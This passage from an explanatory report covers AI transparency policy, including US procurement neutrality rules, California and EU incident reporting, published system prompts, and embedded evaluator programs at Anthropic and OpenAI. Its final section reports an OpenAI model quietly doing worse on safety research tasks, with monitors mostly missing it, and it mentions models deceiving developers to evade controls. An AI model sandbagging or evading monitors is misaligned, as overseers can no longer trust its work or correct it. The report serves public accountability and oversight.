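The order also accepts a system prompt as evidence, but only for a narrow purpose. The neutrality principle forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Vendors may meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so a vendor can disclose something other than the prompt. A prompt also doesn't prove that a model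 meets the order's other principle, truthfulness.

The exception apparently lets a company sell the government a model with a partisan instruction as long as users can readily find the instruction, while a milder hidden instruction would break the rule. This is odd, but it makes sense if the aim is to let people discount a slanted answer. However, giving a prompt to a purchasing office doesn't make it accessible to the person using the chatbot.

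### What agencies ask vendors for

The White House's budget office explained how to apply the order in December 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) doesn't mention the altered images, and it gives system prompts a smaller role than the order might suggest. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

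- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

The prompt is on a second, optional list, for agencies that decide they need to know more. They can ask for instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. If the vendor is reselling another company's model, agencies can also ask whether the vendor has added its own system prompt. The list also covers any change the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's regulations, so a company that rewrote a prompt to satisfy the EU might have to tell an American agency.

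If a federal employee notices that a chatbot keeps leaving out one side's evidence when it summarizes research, the employee can report this through a process that every agency had to set up by 11 March 2026. The agency can then ask the vendor to correct the problem. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, the vendor pays to remove the model, which is a stronger remedy than most critics of a system prompt have had.

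Members of the public have much less recourse. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot can't sue under it. They could request the vendor's documents under freedom of information law, but agencies may withhold confidential business information.

The guidance applies in full to language models, but agencies buying image generators, the kind of product that prompted it, need only draw on it "where practicable". It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) was still issuing instructions on applying it in May 2026.

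### Can a buyer be neutral about neutrality?

Critics object that the order lets the government shape models' answers about politics. TechYes quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a cofounder of the AI-testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, saying that AI free of ideological bias is "impossible to do in practice". It also calls Trump's examples politically lopsided. All three examples do concern race or gender, and the only dogma Trump names is one his administration opposes. A vendor that wants federal contracts has a clear reason to remove anything officials might call DEI, and much less reason to look for a slant the other way.

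Trump's reply, in the order itself, is that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models sold to private customers, but has an obligation not to buy one that sacrifices accuracy to an ideology. This is a good answer for a single purchase, since any customer may refuse a product it considers unreliable.

It is less convincing about the wider effect, because companies sell the government much the same models that everyone else uses. The effect on other users depends on how a vendor complies. A vendor can easily write a separate system prompt for federal customers without changing the public version, but if it retrains the model, the change affects everyone.

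The budget office softened the order in two ways. It dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle, and it relied mainly on asking for documents. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance doesn't forbid agencies to buy any particular model. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts only weakly. Because the standard is vague and the evidence comes mostly from the seller, much depends on the judgment of the officials in office.

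### Incident reports that stay with the authorities

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This applies whether or not they want to sell to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties from large developers of up to $1 million per violation.

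The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The flattering GPT-4o update, Grok's antisemitic posts and Claude's server bugs would almost certainly not have qualified.

The reports don't become public. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary of anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027. California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which may help critics more. A critic who finds such a statement in a published report can take it to the attorney general.

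In Europe, companies that follow the Code report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Deaths and serious harm to health are also covered, with longer deadlines, so the European duty could apply to a user's suicide that the California law would not cover. These reports aren't routinely published either, so neither law has produced the public incident log that state attorneys general asked for in December 2025.

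### What companies still publish

Officials don't publish most of what they receive, so the public still depends on what companies choose to release. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. It gave the other six (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) the same entry: "No transparency on system prompts for frontier systems."

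The institute's entry for xAI says the company "regularly releases the full text" of Grok's prompts, but xAI stopped updating the published prompts that month. Anthropic still publishes Claude's prompts and revised several in November 2026, but it still omits the tool descriptions, as the institute had noted. OpenAI's entry now needs a qualification because the company publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex, but not those for ChatGPT. There is no sign that any of the other five companies has begun to publish the prompts for its chat products.

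A year later, only Anthropic among the eight companies is known to keep a current public record of its chatbot's prompts. xAI, OpenAI and Google have promised to give theirs to the AI Office, so it may now be able to read prompts that the public cannot.

### METR's access at Anthropic

No law requires a company to let researchers work inside it, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to doing so in September 2026. The company also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to them, since some of it would help malicious users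 or competitors.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Under the publication terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

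This is an improvement on METR's earlier work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

The first results of such access come from METR, which read the private version of an Anthropic report. In the public version, in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

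The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure Anthropic was of it. No outsider could have discovered that by studying Claude. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

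Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to take much of its reasoning on trust. It begins with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to METR, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which is far broader than the categories announced in October. METR and Anthropic may have agreed on separate terms for this assessment. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

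In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges the ties and has since disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is some evidence of independence. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators keeping resident examiners in large banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

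Funding is a related problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic conceded that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

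### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

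Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) gives more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
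| Access | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the assessor discuss redactions? | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
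| Further limit | | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reason is weaker when the finding is that a model flatters people, because users who knew about it could protect themselves.

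In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts assessors at Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

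Von Arx is right to care about Slack, because OpenAI's staff reportedly used it to discuss GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April 2025 launch. An assessor who saw test results but not the messages might have missed the warning.

Two of Transluce's terms partly make up for these limits. It will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements about redactions to that committee. Unlike a blog post, a board committee can press management to act, but it is part of the organization under review. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

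### Two reports that outsiders can't check alone

Both companies published accounts in late 2026 that show why inside access matters. In October, Anthropic reported on unintended actions its models had taken, without naming any of the organizations affected. This can be reasonable, since an organization may not want others to know that an AI agent reached its systems. But readers can't ask an unnamed organization when it noticed the problem, what it lost, or whether it agrees with Anthropic's account. In July, METR had published a list of the questions an outside investigation of such incidents should answer and the access it might need. METR's staff at Anthropic could compare the report with the company's records and say whether it was fair, even if they had to leave out customers' names.

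OpenAI's November report described a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. OpenAI admitted that its monitors had mostly missed the behavior and that it hadn't found the exact cause.

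OpenAI had little to gain by inventing such a result, which makes the report more believable. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's tasks and grading method. They could write their own pairs of tasks, but a different result might only reflect the different tasks. A researcher inside the company could rerun the original tasks, check that the two sets were equally hard, and search the training records for when the gap appeared.

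METR's first planned assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception. If Transluce finds that the tests miss such behavior in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the board committee but can't publish the result.
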